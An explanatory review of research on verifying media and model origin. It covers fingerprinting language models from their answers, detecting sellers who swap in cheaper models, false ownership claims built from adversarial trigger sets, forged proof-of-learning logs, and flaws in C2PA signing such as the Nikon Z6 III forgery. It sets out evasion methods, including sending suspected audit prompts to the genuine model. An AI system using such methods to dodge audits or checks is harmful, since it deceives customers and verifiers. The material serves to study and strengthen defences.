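The traces of diffusion models tended to be harder to remove than those of the older generative adversarial networks, but easier to imitate. All of the generators made small pictures of faces, so the exact success rates may not apply to current commercial services.

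### Recognising a language model by its answers

A customer who pays for a language model over the internet sees only its answers, and asking the model its name is not a reliable way to identify it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that many models give the wrong name. SOLAR and OpenChat answered that they were OpenAI models, probably because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. A seller can also give the model a false name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the customer's question.

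LLMmap is a program that identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. A useful question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, even when its system prompt and settings change. Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 candidate questions and chose eight that worked well together.

The candidate prompts included questions about the model's training, harmful requests and sentences that mix languages. Models refuse harmful requests in characteristic words, and a system prompt rarely changes the refusal. Even a wrong answer about the model's maker helps identify the model if it always gives that answer. For some questions, adding an instruction to ignore everything earlier made the answers more consistent.

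LLMmap converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network compares the results with those of known models. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated applications with many system prompts and settings. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. A second version of LLMmap stores each model's fingerprint in a database, so users can add new models without retraining the network.

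LLMmap is less accurate when someone has modified the model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to identify which original model each of 22 suspect models came from. LLMmap ranked the correct original first for only five, and in its top three for 11. This task is harder than the one LLMmap was designed for, but it matters to companies that want to use fingerprints to prove that someone copied their model.

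### Selling a cheaper model under another name

A seller saves money by advertising a large model and answering with a smaller one. A subtler substitute is a quantised copy of the advertised model, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how well customers can detect such substitutions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

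Three kinds of evasion worked in their experiments. The simplest was a system prompt telling the model that it was Llama, made by Meta. Asking the model its name then became much less reliable, although some models occasionally contradicted the prompt. Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap to work despite changes to the system prompt, so a false name alone probably wouldn't defeat it.

Quantised copies were hard to detect even when nothing was done to disguise them. Classifiers trained to distinguish their text from the original models' text were right 49–52% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy and different sizes of the same model with about 80%. Standard benchmarks didn't help much either. On one general knowledge test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.2% and its quantised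 copy scored 77.8%.

The third evasion was to mix answers from the advertised model with answers from the substitute. Cai and colleagues used a statistical test that compares a service's answers with a collection known to come from the advertised model. When a quantised copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it was set to flag an honest service. Mixing also saves the seller less than full substitution, because the real model still writes the other four fifths.

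Cai and colleagues describe the most worrying evasion but didn't test it. A seller could send questions that look like a test to the advertised model and answer everything else with a cheaper one. If one request in a hundred looks like a test, the seller still keeps about 99% of the savings. The seller could also store the advertised model's answers to well-known test questions.

This evasion seems practical, because a seller could use simple text matching to recognise a fixed list of published questions. LLMmap can handle reworded questions, which makes matching harder, but a harmful request or a jumble of languages still stands out from a customer's usual requests. It is unknown how often a seller would recognise a carefully disguised test.

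Audits published in 2026 do better at catching outright substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a test for gateways, which resell access to many companies' models. The test flagged a completely different model 78% of the time and a small change in the right model's randomness setting only 8% of the time. But when a different model had written every answer, the test estimated on average that only 53% of the answers had been replaced.

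The test also wrongly flagged the genuine model as a different one 61% of the time when its reasoning effort, the amount of work it does before answering, changed between minimum and high. A customer who paid for high effort and got minimum could fairly complain about the effort, but not about getting a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which examines mixing as well as full substitution across 16 models, defines a false positive as flagging the advertised model under its reference settings. Even if the false positive rate is low by that definition, an honest seller who uses other settings could still be flagged.

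Honest sellers of the same model can return different outputs. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Different hardware and software can slightly change a model's calculations, which can change a word in the output, and that word affects all the words that follow.

Token probabilities give the customer more evidence than text does, but many sellers don't provide them, and the customer needs a copy of the advertised model for comparison. A seller could also return the correct probabilities only when it suspects a test, though again nobody in the study tried this.

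Cai and colleagues consider special hardware the most reliable solution. This hardware, called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program and model it is running. In their test, using it reduced the number of words a busy service could produce by less than 3%. The seller has to agree to use the hardware, and the customer has to trust its maker instead of the seller.

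### What each side can keep secret

Someone forging a camera's sensor pattern needs photographs taken by that camera but doesn't need to know how the checking program works. The camera's owner can't change the pattern or recall pictures that are already public, but can keep the uncompressed originals private. JPEG compression destroys the finest part of the pattern, so a check that relies on that part is harder to fool with a pattern copied from compressed photographs. However, this check works only on uncompressed pictures, which people rarely share. Cameras that sign their files avoid the problem of public photographs by relying on a secret key.

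The maker of an image generator can't hide its traces either, because every customer receives pictures that contain them. The checker can hide only the detection method, which made forgery much harder in Yao and Juarez's tests. Against the most accurate method, forgeries succeeded almost every time when the attacker had the method and 6% of the time when the attacker used a substitute. But they doubt that methods used in forensic work can stay secret, and a defendant would have good reason to demand an explanation of the evidence.

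A dishonest seller of language models can pass a fingerprint test without understanding the fingerprint, provided it can guess which questions are tests and send them to the advertised model. The customer can make tests harder to spot by writing new questions for each audit and mixing them with ordinary requests, from an account the seller has no reason to suspect. Each new question must also be put to a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Ordinary questions are likely to reveal less about the model than strange ones, so a customer who wants to avoid notice will probably have to ask more of them.

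## Can someone falsely prove that a model is theirs?

Someone can falsely prove that a model is theirs if the judge looks only at how the model answers a few prepared inputs. A dishonest accuser can prepare inputs that nearly every model for the same task answers in the same wrong way. A thief can also fake a training log, which is another kind of proof.

Owners need proof of ownership because copied models are hard to recognise. A thief may take the model file, or may train a new model on the original's answers to many questions. If the thief then sells access over the internet, the owner sees only the suspect model's answers. Fingerprints that identify the model behind an interface can raise suspicion, but an ownership test has to settle a dispute in which either party may be lying.

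### How an ownership test works

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 16 ownership tests and found that they share one procedure. The owner prepares a trigger set, a list of inputs paired with answers that unrelated models wouldn't give. To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give wrong answers to these inputs, such as calling an abstract painting a truck. To fingerprint a model, the owner leaves it unchanged and looks for inputs that the model already answers unusually.

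The owner then registers a commitment to the model and the trigger set. A commitment is a short code that hides the data but lets a judge check later that nobody has changed it. A trusted registry adds a timestamp.

In a dispute, the judge puts the trigger set to both models and computes the share of matches for each:

$$A(F)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[F(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ y_i\neq f(x_i)\bigr].$$

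Here $F(x_i)$ is the model's answer to input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the registered answer, and $f(x_i)$ is the correct one. Only wrong answers count, because any two good models share most of their correct answers. If both shares exceed a threshold and the accuser registered first, the judge rules that the suspect model is a copy.

The judge sets the threshold by experiment. Liu and colleagues did this for a simple watermark on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Unrelated models matched at most 10% of the triggers, about what chance would give, and copies matched at least 48%. A threshold of 10% could lead the judge to mistake an unrelated model for a copy, while one of 48% would let a thief avoid detection by altering the copy a little more. Liu and colleagues consider a value in between, here 29%, the most sensible choice.

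### Two owners and one watermark

The ambiguity problem is much older and arose with watermarks on pictures. Suppose Alice adds a faint pattern *a* to her photograph *P* and publishes *P* + *a*. Bob subtracts his own pattern *b* and presents *P* + *a* − *b* as his original. The published picture equals Bob's "original" plus *b*, just as it equals Alice's original plus *a*. Each can also find their own pattern in the other's original, so we can't tell from the watermarks alone who is lying.

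Someone who has a copy of a model can fake proof that it is theirs. They can search for inputs that produce strange answers and claim to have planted them, or train the copy a little further to add a second watermark.

Timestamps defeat this kind of forgery if the real owner registers before releasing anything. Bob can't compute his false original until he has Alice's published picture, so his registration will be later than hers. Similarly, a forger who needs the finished model can't register a false claim until after the owner has released it.

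But a timestamp shows only when someone submitted evidence. If the owner never registers the model, a thief who registers the stolen copy will have the earlier date. When Liu and colleagues wrote, they knew of no model with a timestamp, so model owners in general were exposed to this attack. Timestamps also don't protect against an accuser whose evidence is older than the model they accuse.

### Accusing a model that doesn't exist yet

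The false-claim attack of Liu and colleagues produces such evidence. The accuser trains a model for some common task, along with several helper models, on the kind of data that other developers are likely to use. The accuser then takes ordinary pictures and alters them slightly until all of these models give the same wrong answer. For a chosen wrong answer *y′*, the program looks for a small change *r* to the picture *x* that minimises

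$$L\bigl(F_0(x+r),\,y'\bigr)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L\bigl(F_j(x+r),\,y'\bigr),$$

where $F_0$ is the accuser's main model, $F_1$ to $F_m$ are the helpers, and *L* is low when a model answers *y′*. No pixel may change by more than 16 brightness levels, so people can still easily see what the picture shows. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples.

The accuser registers 100 of these pictures as a trigger set. When another developer later releases a model for the same task, the accuser claims it is a copy. The judge finds that both models give the registered wrong answers and that the accuser registered first.

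This accuser designs the trigger set to work on everyone's models, rather than training a model on it as an honest owner would. The judge receives the same kind of file either way. On CIFAR-10, making the trigger set took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the ten helpers took another three hours. The accuser can reuse the set against any number of later models.

### Why the pictures fool other people's models

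The usual explanation is that models trained on similar data learn similar clues, including some too faint for people to notice. Suppose a certain fine texture is more common in pictures of cats than of trucks. Many models will learn to associate it with cats, so adding a trace of it to a picture of a truck pushes all of them towards "cat". Each model also has its own quirks, and a change that exploits only one model's quirks won't work on other models. The helpers prevent this, because a change that fools eleven models probably exploits something they have in common.

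The results of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested CIFAR-10 triggers that had to produce one particular wrong answer. The suspect model gave the required answer for 69% of them when it differed from the accuser's model in both architecture and training pictures, 78% when the two shared only their training pictures, and 100% when they shared only their architecture. Even the "different" training pictures came from the same collection, though, so these tests don't show how well the attack would work against a model trained on rare or private data.

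An accuser can falsely claim a model that is considerably better than their own. An accuser whose model had 75% accuracy was able to claim one with 86%.

### How often the false claims succeeded

Liu and colleagues attacked four watermarks and two fingerprints. The table covers five of the six in the hardest setting, where the accuser and the accused used different architectures and training pictures. The figures are the percentage of triggers that the accused model matched. An accusation succeeds if this percentage exceeds the judge's threshold. The strict threshold is the lowest match among known copies.

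| Evidence the owner registers | CIFAR-10 match | Middle / strict threshold | ImageNet match | Middle / strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures with wrong labels | 94 | 29 / 48 | 73 | 24 / 32 |
| Marked pictures that the model learns together with ordinary ones | 69 | 33 / 64 | 88 | 38 / 63 |
| Ordinary pictures with a hidden trigger | 94 | 62 / 100 | 73 | 65 / 100 |
| Wrong answers given to a few customer queries | 69 | 39 / 76 | 88 | 43 / 82 |
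| Pictures that should fool only the model and its copies | 94 | 58 / 87 | 73 | 30 / 46 |

Every false claim passed the middle threshold. Three failed at the strict one: both claims against the hidden-trigger watermark, and the CIFAR-10 claim against the watermark in customer answers. But a strict threshold of 100% is useless against theft, because a thief can evade it by changing one answer in a hundred.

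The remaining test, dataset inference, checks whether the suspect model is unusually confident in its answers on the owner's training data. False claims got the maximum score on both collections, but this is weak evidence of the attack's strength because the test was already failing without an attack. On CIFAR-10, unrelated models scored up to 90% of the maximum, while some real copies scored only 73%.

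Liu and colleagues also accused Amazon's commercial face analysis service, Rekognition. They knew neither its architecture nor its training data, and they trained their own models on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. The service matched 68% of their triggers, enough to pass all five tests in the table at either threshold. Two of those tests barely worked on faces even without the attack. For the hidden-trigger watermark, copies matched 56% and unrelated models up to 55%. For the watermark learned together with ordinary pictures, some copies matched less than unrelated models did. The dataset inference result is stronger evidence, because Amazon's score rose from zero before the attack to 99.9% of the maximum after it.

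The experiments favour the attacker in one way, because Liu and colleagues started with two helpers and added more until the match was high enough. An accuser can't tune the attack like this against a model that doesn't exist yet, but they could set aside a few models of their own and test the triggers on those.

### What a judge can do about it

The most practical defence is for the judge to train several unrelated models and test them on the trigger set. If the test also identifies these models as copies, the evidence is worthless. An accuser who brings many disputes could learn how the judge's models behave and design triggers that don't identify them as copies, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive.

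This defence depends on timestamps. Without them, the accuser can wait until the other model is public and then search for inputs that only that model and their own get wrong. The judge's models would answer these inputs correctly, so the evidence would look sound.

The judge could instead create the trigger set. For a fingerprint, the judge only needs to do this once a dispute begins. For a watermark, the owner has to train the model on the triggers before releasing it, so the judge would have to help develop every protected model, including the great majority that are never disputed.

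Innocent developers can also protect themselves against false claims by training on adversarial examples, but this is a heavy burden. In a CIFAR-10 test, it cut the match from 94% to 32.5%, which is still above the middle threshold for the simplest watermark. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

### Requiring a chosen target

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, blame false claims on tests that accept any agreement between two models. Some fingerprints compare the models' full outputs, including their confidence in each possible answer. An accuser can fool these without adversarial examples by altering pictures in the opposite direction, to make them abnormally easy. Every competent model then gives the right answer with great confidence, so the outputs look alike.

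Shao and colleagues tried this on three such fingerprints, using models that recognise dog breeds or flowers. The evidence is clear only for ModelDiff. On the dog models, the attack reduced the average distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. With Zest, unrelated models moved closer but remained 20–36% farther away than the average copy. SAC separated copies from unrelated models poorly even before the attack, and the attack hardly changed its distances.

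FIT-Print requires the outputs to spell out a target that the owner registers in advance, such as a small black-and-white logo of 256 bits. The owner alters the test pictures until the model and several modified copies of it produce the logo. In one version, each bit comes from a pair of pictures, the original $x_i$ and its altered form $x_i+r_i$:

$$b_i=\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\cos(M(x_i+r_i),\,M(x_i))-\cos(\pi/8)\bigr).$$

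*M* gives the model's output as a list of probabilities, and the first cosine measures how similar the two lists are. The bit is +1 if the similarity is above 0.92 and −1 otherwise. Another version covers up parts of a picture and reads each bit from how much the model's uncertainty depends on one part.

The judge accepts the claim if at most 80 of the 256 bits are wrong. If an unrelated model produced each bit by coin toss, it would get 128 wrong on average and pass less than once in a billion tries.

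In the main experiment, FIT-Print recognised all 48 copies, including those that the copier had retrained, trimmed or adapted to a new task. It flagged none of the 144 pairings of a protected model with an unrelated one. The five older fingerprints that also need only the model's outputs wrongly flagged between 4% and 40% of the same pairings, even though nobody was cheating. Zero false alarms out of 144 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, or higher if the models resembled one another, which they probably did because they all descended from four originals.

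Shao and colleagues also simulated an accuser who tailors the test pictures to unrelated models. None of the accused models came close enough to the target to pass. This is the best evidence that FIT-Print resists false claims. However, the simulated accuser used the normal procedure, which penalises large changes to the pictures, and a real accuser could ignore that penalty.

The choice of target is another weakness. By the formula above, an unaltered picture gives +1 on every model, because its output is identical to itself, so a target of all +1s would match every model. The judge would have to insist on a mixture, and even then the accuser could match all the +1s with unaltered pictures. If half the target were +1 and half −1, only 48 of the 128 remaining bits would have to come out right. The one-in-a-billion figure assumes random bits, so it doesn't apply to an accuser who exploits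 this.

FIT-Print needs little computation. Preparing the test pictures took at most about 33 minutes, even for the largest model tested, and the owner does it only once. The owner also has to make the modified copies, but five were enough. The bigger obstacle is that FIT-Print needs a trusted registry, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that none exists yet. They also offer no proof that false claims are impossible.

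FIT-Print works less well when the suspect service returns only its top answer. In that setting, unrelated models got 37–40% of the bits wrong on average, not far above the 31.6% maximum for passing the test. None of them passed, but the test could no longer recognise copies adapted to a new task.

### Language models

Shao and colleagues applied FIT-Print to two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT. At most 19% of the bits were wrong, below the test's limit of 23%. This shows that an owner can fingerprint a language model this way, but not that the fingerprint resists false claims, because the test included neither a dishonest accuser nor unrelated language models.

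Newer fingerprints for language models use optimised prompts that make a model produce a set phrase. An accuser could presumably optimise a prompt against many public models at once, as Liu and colleagues did with pictures. But the judge can test the suspicious prompt on a dozen unrelated language models without having to train any, because many are freely available.

### A training log as proof

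*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replacing trigger sets with a log that developers save while they train a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many thousands of small steps. The log records the weights at regular intervals, the training settings, and which data the developer used at each step.

The judge picks some of the saved weights, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next entry in the log. The two never agree exactly, because graphics processors introduce tiny differences. The judge therefore accepts the entry if

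$$\lVert W_{t+k}-W'_{t+k}\rVert\le\delta,$$

where $W_{t+k}$ are the logged weights, $W'_{t+k}$ are the weights that the judge obtained, and δ is the tolerance. To save time, the judge may check only the largest changes in each epoch, which is one pass through the training data.

A thief has the finished weights but not the training log. Jia and colleagues argued that reconstructing the training backwards would take at least as much work as doing it honestly. Even if they are right, the log has limited use as proof of ownership because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it covers only an identical copy. A thief can avoid detection by changing the stolen model slightly.

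### Faking the log

A thief can fake a training record without reconstructing the real training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, made up a path to the finished weights and then altered training data to fit it. They chose starting weights that looked properly random but lay close to the finished ones, then spaced the intermediate weights evenly between the two so that each entry was within δ of the next.

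Zhang and colleagues altered the training pictures, invisibly to the eye, until the model already fitted them almost perfectly. The model then had almost nothing left to learn from them, so when the judge repeats the steps, the weights barely change and are still within δ of the next entry.

On CIFAR-10, the faster version of the attack passed the check and took less time than honest training when the forged log had 1,000 to 6,000 steps. Real training took 78,000 steps. Shorter logs failed the check, and longer ones took more time to forge than honest training. If forging time is proportional to log length, the shortest successful forgery took about a sixth of the time of honest training. The attack also worked when the thief's training images differed from the owner's, and when the thief used slower hardware.

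The inventors of proof-of-learning replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) that the forgery depended on lenient settings. Zhang and colleagues had saved the weights every 100 steps, which requires a large tolerance. When Fang and colleagues reduced the interval and the tolerance tenfold on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the attack no longer worked. The judge chooses these settings and so could have prevented the attack.

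Fang and colleagues then found a stronger attack on their own scheme. The forger again places the intermediate weights on a straight line, but doesn't alter the data and instead logs a learning rate close to zero. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose the starting and finished weights are one unit apart and the tolerance, δ, is 0.008. With 250 evenly spaced steps, each entry is 0.004 from the next. When the judge repeats a step, the weights barely move, so they end up about 0.004 from the next entry, which is within the tolerance, and the log passes. The forger does no training and can list random data. The attack works even if the judge checks every entry. Shrinking the tolerance doesn't help much, because the forger can add more entries, while honest logs start to fail.

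Another of their attacks works when the judge takes the shortcut of checking only the five largest changes in each epoch. The forger performs five real training updates with a high learning rate and invents the rest. In the experiments, the judge always picked the five real ones. The forger has to know how many updates the judge will check, so a judge who secretly checks more would catch the fraud.

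### A tighter check

Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that depends on how far the weights move. If *g* is the change recorded in the log and *g′* is the change that the judge obtains, the judge accepts the entry only if

$$\lVert g-g'\rVert<\min(\lVert g\rVert,\lVert g'\rVert).$$

In the example above, the log records a change of 0.004 and the judge gets almost none. The difference is larger than the judge's own change, so the entry fails. The rule also rejects an entry if its change and the judge's point in very different directions. It stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues don't claim that it would stop all future ones. It can't catch an invented entry that the judge never checks.

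A cleverer thief might use the finished weights to find a shorter path consisting only of genuine training steps, and the resulting log would pass any check. Fang and colleagues found no practical way to do this. Simply retraining doesn't work because it ends at different weights. When they trained the same small network repeatedly with different random choices, the sets of finished weights were about 71 units apart, although each was only about 55 units from zero. It remains an open problem in the theory of how neural networks learn whether knowing the final weights makes it possible to find a path that takes little compute.

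In principle, a developer could close the gap by attaching a cryptographic proof that each training step was computed correctly, but Zhang and colleagues judged the extra computation overwhelming. Registering commitments to the log during training takes less computation, and Fang and colleagues consider commitments promising. A thief who needs the finished weights to fake a log can't have registered a commitment to it before the owner finished training.

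Early registration doesn't help a customer who pays a contractor to train a model, the other use Jia and colleagues had in mind. The contractor produces the finished weights and the log together, so there is no earlier owner whose registration could contradict them. A contractor could train for a tenth of the agreed time, fill the rest of the log with invented steps and bill for the full amount. The customer would have to repeat enough of the steps to catch this.

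## Can a validly signed record of origin vouch for a false picture?

A validly signed record can vouch for a false picture, because a signature shows only that nobody has changed the record since it was signed. If the record was false or incomplete at that moment, the signature is still valid. A forger can therefore succeed without breaking the cryptography, either by getting a camera or program to sign a false picture or by finding a checking tool that accepts a signature it should reject.

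### How C2PA signs a picture

Manifests are also called Content Credentials in C2PA, the main standard for them. When a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA, the camera records the picture's origin in a set of statements called assertions. An assertion can also record any use of AI.

The camera also computes a hash of the file, a short code that depends on every bit it covers. A typical hash has 256 bits, and changing one pixel changes about half of them. The camera stores this hash as another assertion, which ties the manifest to this file. It leaves the bytes that hold the manifest out of the calculation, since a manifest can't contain a hash of itself.

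The camera then lists each assertion and its hash in a summary called the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, the claim and the signature make up the manifest. Developers sign software and AI model files in much the same way.

A signature doesn't reveal who holds the key, so the camera attaches a certificate, in which an issuing authority vouches for the holder. A higher authority may vouch for that issuer, and so on up a chain. The checking tool follows the chain until it reaches an authority on its trust list, the list of authorities it accepts. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a site belongs to a bank.

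If someone changes the recorded time from 14:00 to 15:00, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they correct the hash, the claim no longer matches the signature. They can sign the new claim with their own key, but then the certificate won't be the camera's.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone used a particular key to sign the record, and that the record and the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. C2PA states in its explainer that credentials don't show whether the information in them is true.

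A camera signs whatever data its sensor and clock produce. Canon warns that its signed capture times come from the camera's internal clock and may not match the real time. A photographer who sets the clock back a week would therefore get a validly signed picture with the wrong date.

A camera can also sign a photograph of a screen that shows an AI-generated picture. Sony's paid Camera Verify service checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. That should help against flat screens but not against staged scenes, which are also three-dimensional.

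heise online's *Photo news*, a German photography column, argues that photographing a screen isn't enough to defeat the system, because the record also covers who took the picture and where. A picture of the US president has little credibility if an unknown person signed it in a distant village. This is a reasonable defence, but it relies on the photographer's reputation. The signature only confirms whose reputation is at stake.

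Some forgeries don't involve a signature. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that someone can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture. A checking tool would ignore the icon, but a person scrolling past might trust it. The same report warns that on poorly secured systems, someone can enter false information before the software signs the record. Since version 2.3, the standard has distinguished manifests signed at a low security level, so checkers can give them less weight.

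### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. About a week later a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken.

The fault was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines two pictures into one and can use an existing file from the memory card as the first. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how Horshack used a second Z6 III, without signing enabled, to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He put the card into the signing camera and combined the picture with one taken with the lens cap on, which was black and added nothing visible. The camera signed the result, and a public checking site run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes C2PA, accepted it.

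Later that month Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* includes his account. He wrote a program that converts an ordinary image file into Nikon's raw format, so he no longer had to photograph a screen. The signed picture came out in two tones because he hadn't finished the colour conversion, but he said this wasn't a limit of the method.

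Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. It then told customers it would invalidate every certificate it had loaded onto cameras since the launch. Genuine photographs signed with those certificates also lost their proof of origin.

But the forgeries could still pass verification. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that cameras with a certificate could keep signing images until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. The verification tools available also didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced that check, his forgeries failed.

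The problem lasted for months. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA, examined an AI picture that Horshack had signed with the camera. Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid long after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. heise online points out that the harm was probably small because few people were using the system.

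Nikon promised to announce on its cloud site when the service resumed, but there is no public sign that it has. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* describes changes to remote shooting, autofocus and exposure in the later firmware version 2.01, but none to signing or the multiple-exposure mode.

### Why revocation is hard

Revoking a certificate declares that it should no longer be trusted, but this works only if the camera or the checker receives the notice. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, warns that a camera that stays offline after a revocation still displays its certificate as valid, so a forger has good reason to keep the camera offline.

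The checker therefore has to look up the certificate's status, but C2PA makes this step optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is asking an online service about a particular certificate. If each camera has its own certificate, the service can learn that someone is examining a particular photographer's work.

A checker could instead download a list of all revoked certificates and search it locally, so that nobody learns which certificate it is looking up. C2PA forbids such lists. Golaszewski and colleagues consider this a mistake because lists protect privacy better. However, lists grow as more certificates are revoked, and a checker with last week's list will miss this week's revocations. With either method, a checker that can't get an up-to-date answer has to choose between rejecting honest pictures and accepting forged ones.

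Deciding what to do with older pictures is also hard. If a thief steals a camera on Friday, the pictures its owner signed on Thursday are still genuine. A trusted timestamp, in which an independent service certifies that a signature existed at a given time, lets a checker accept the Thursday pictures and reject later ones. But a cut-off date wouldn't have helped Nikon, because its camera had the fault from the day the service started, so a genuine photograph and a forgery could have the same date.

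Certificates also expire, which can make a genuine picture fail. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Around the time that checking tools were rejecting this picture, one of them was accepting the forgery from Horshack's camera.

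### Dates and places outside the signature

Golaszewski and colleagues also analysed the standard with formal methods, which use mathematical models to search for ways to break a protocol. They found that someone can replace a picture's trusted timestamp without detection, because the timestamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp.

An honest timestamp service certifies the current time, so the easiest use of this flaw would be to make an old picture look new. Someone could present a photograph of one war as evidence from a war years later. The signed record might still contain the earlier time from the camera's clock. A viewer would then have two dates, one from a clock that may be wrong and one from a timestamp that anyone could have replaced.

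Locations can be even easier to change. The standard lets a camera leave parts of the file out of the hash, so that people can later remove private details without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location out of the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed picture, and a certified checking tool displayed the false place without a warning. They recommend additional signatures so that private details can be removed safely. The Pixel and version 2.3 of the standard include some of their suggestions, but the researchers report that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

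### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Horshack made the pug picture with Google's Gemini, so the signed version may have carried a SynthID watermark that contradicted its manifest, if the mark survived the conversion. A tool that reads only manifests wouldn't have detected the contradiction.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Integrity Clash" for cases where a picture's valid manifest presents it as human work but its watermark identifies it as AI-generated. Each check passes when run separately.

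The researchers generated 500 pictures with SDXL and marked them with Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They then signed copies of each picture with two different manifests. One stated that an AI model had created the picture. The other stated that someone had edited it in a photo editor, and left out the field for AI origin. The standard doesn't require that field, so the second manifest was as valid as the first.

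All 500 pictures with the misleading manifest passed the signature check, and the watermark detector read 99.9% of their bits correctly on average. Nemecek and colleagues also tried compressing the pictures, cropping them or simulating a screenshot before signing them. The detector still read at least 90% of the bits correctly in every picture, above the 75% needed to report a watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues submitted the same picture to the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking site twice, once with each manifest. The site labelled the picture AI-generated when it carried the accurate manifest. With the misleading one, it labelled the picture human-edited and didn't mention AI. Both times, the site also warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They expect that a forger could avoid this warning by exporting the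 picture from a commercial editor that signs its output, but they didn't test this.

They describe the misleading manifest as "asserting human authorship", which is a little too strong. The manifest records an edit and omits the picture's origin, leaving the viewer to assume that a person made it.

Their proposed solution is to run both checks and compare the results:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark? | Conclusion |
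|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence of origin |
| No | Yes | Evidence of AI, but no signed history |
| Yes | No | The signed history is the only evidence |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two signals agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't disclose AI | Yes | The two signals conflict |

The joint check classified all 3,500 test pictures correctly. This was an easy test, though, because every watermark was either intact or absent and nobody tried to evade the check. The test also included no genuine photographs, so its lack of false alarms doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag real ones.

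A forger could evade the joint check by removing the watermark before signing. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the watermark's absence would be observable, but real photographs don't have an AI watermark either, so the picture would look like an ordinary signed photograph. Many generators never add a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

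The joint check also needs a detector for each company's watermark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* notes that keeping watermarking methods private improves security but makes public checking harder. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that the standard could instead require editing programs to look for a watermark before they sign a picture. This would catch the problem earlier, but the programs would need the same detectors.

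When the signals conflict, the joint check doesn't show which one is misleading. The picture may be AI-generated, or it may be a real photograph that its owner extended with AI. An attacker may also have forged the watermark on a real photograph. That would change the pixels and break the original signature, so the attacker would have to sign the picture again. The photographer could then rebut the claim that the photograph is AI-generated by producing the original signed file. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a conflict as a reason for a reviewer to investigate, which is more sensible than automatically labelling the picture a fake.

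### Borrowing another picture's record

A watermark can also link a picture to its manifest after somebody has stripped the manifest from the file. The watermark contains an identification number, which the checker uses to find a copy of the manifest online. This makes the record harder to lose, but it also lets a forger attach a genuine record to a fake by copying the watermark from a signed photograph.

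According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the detector finds a valid number that belongs to a different picture, so the checker gives the fake the wrong origin. The signature on the retrieved manifest is genuine. The hash in that manifest won't match the fake, but it also won't match a legitimate copy that a website has compressed, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a picture is fake. A checker could reduce the risk by also retrieving the original picture and showing the two side by side.

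### Is the standard to blame?

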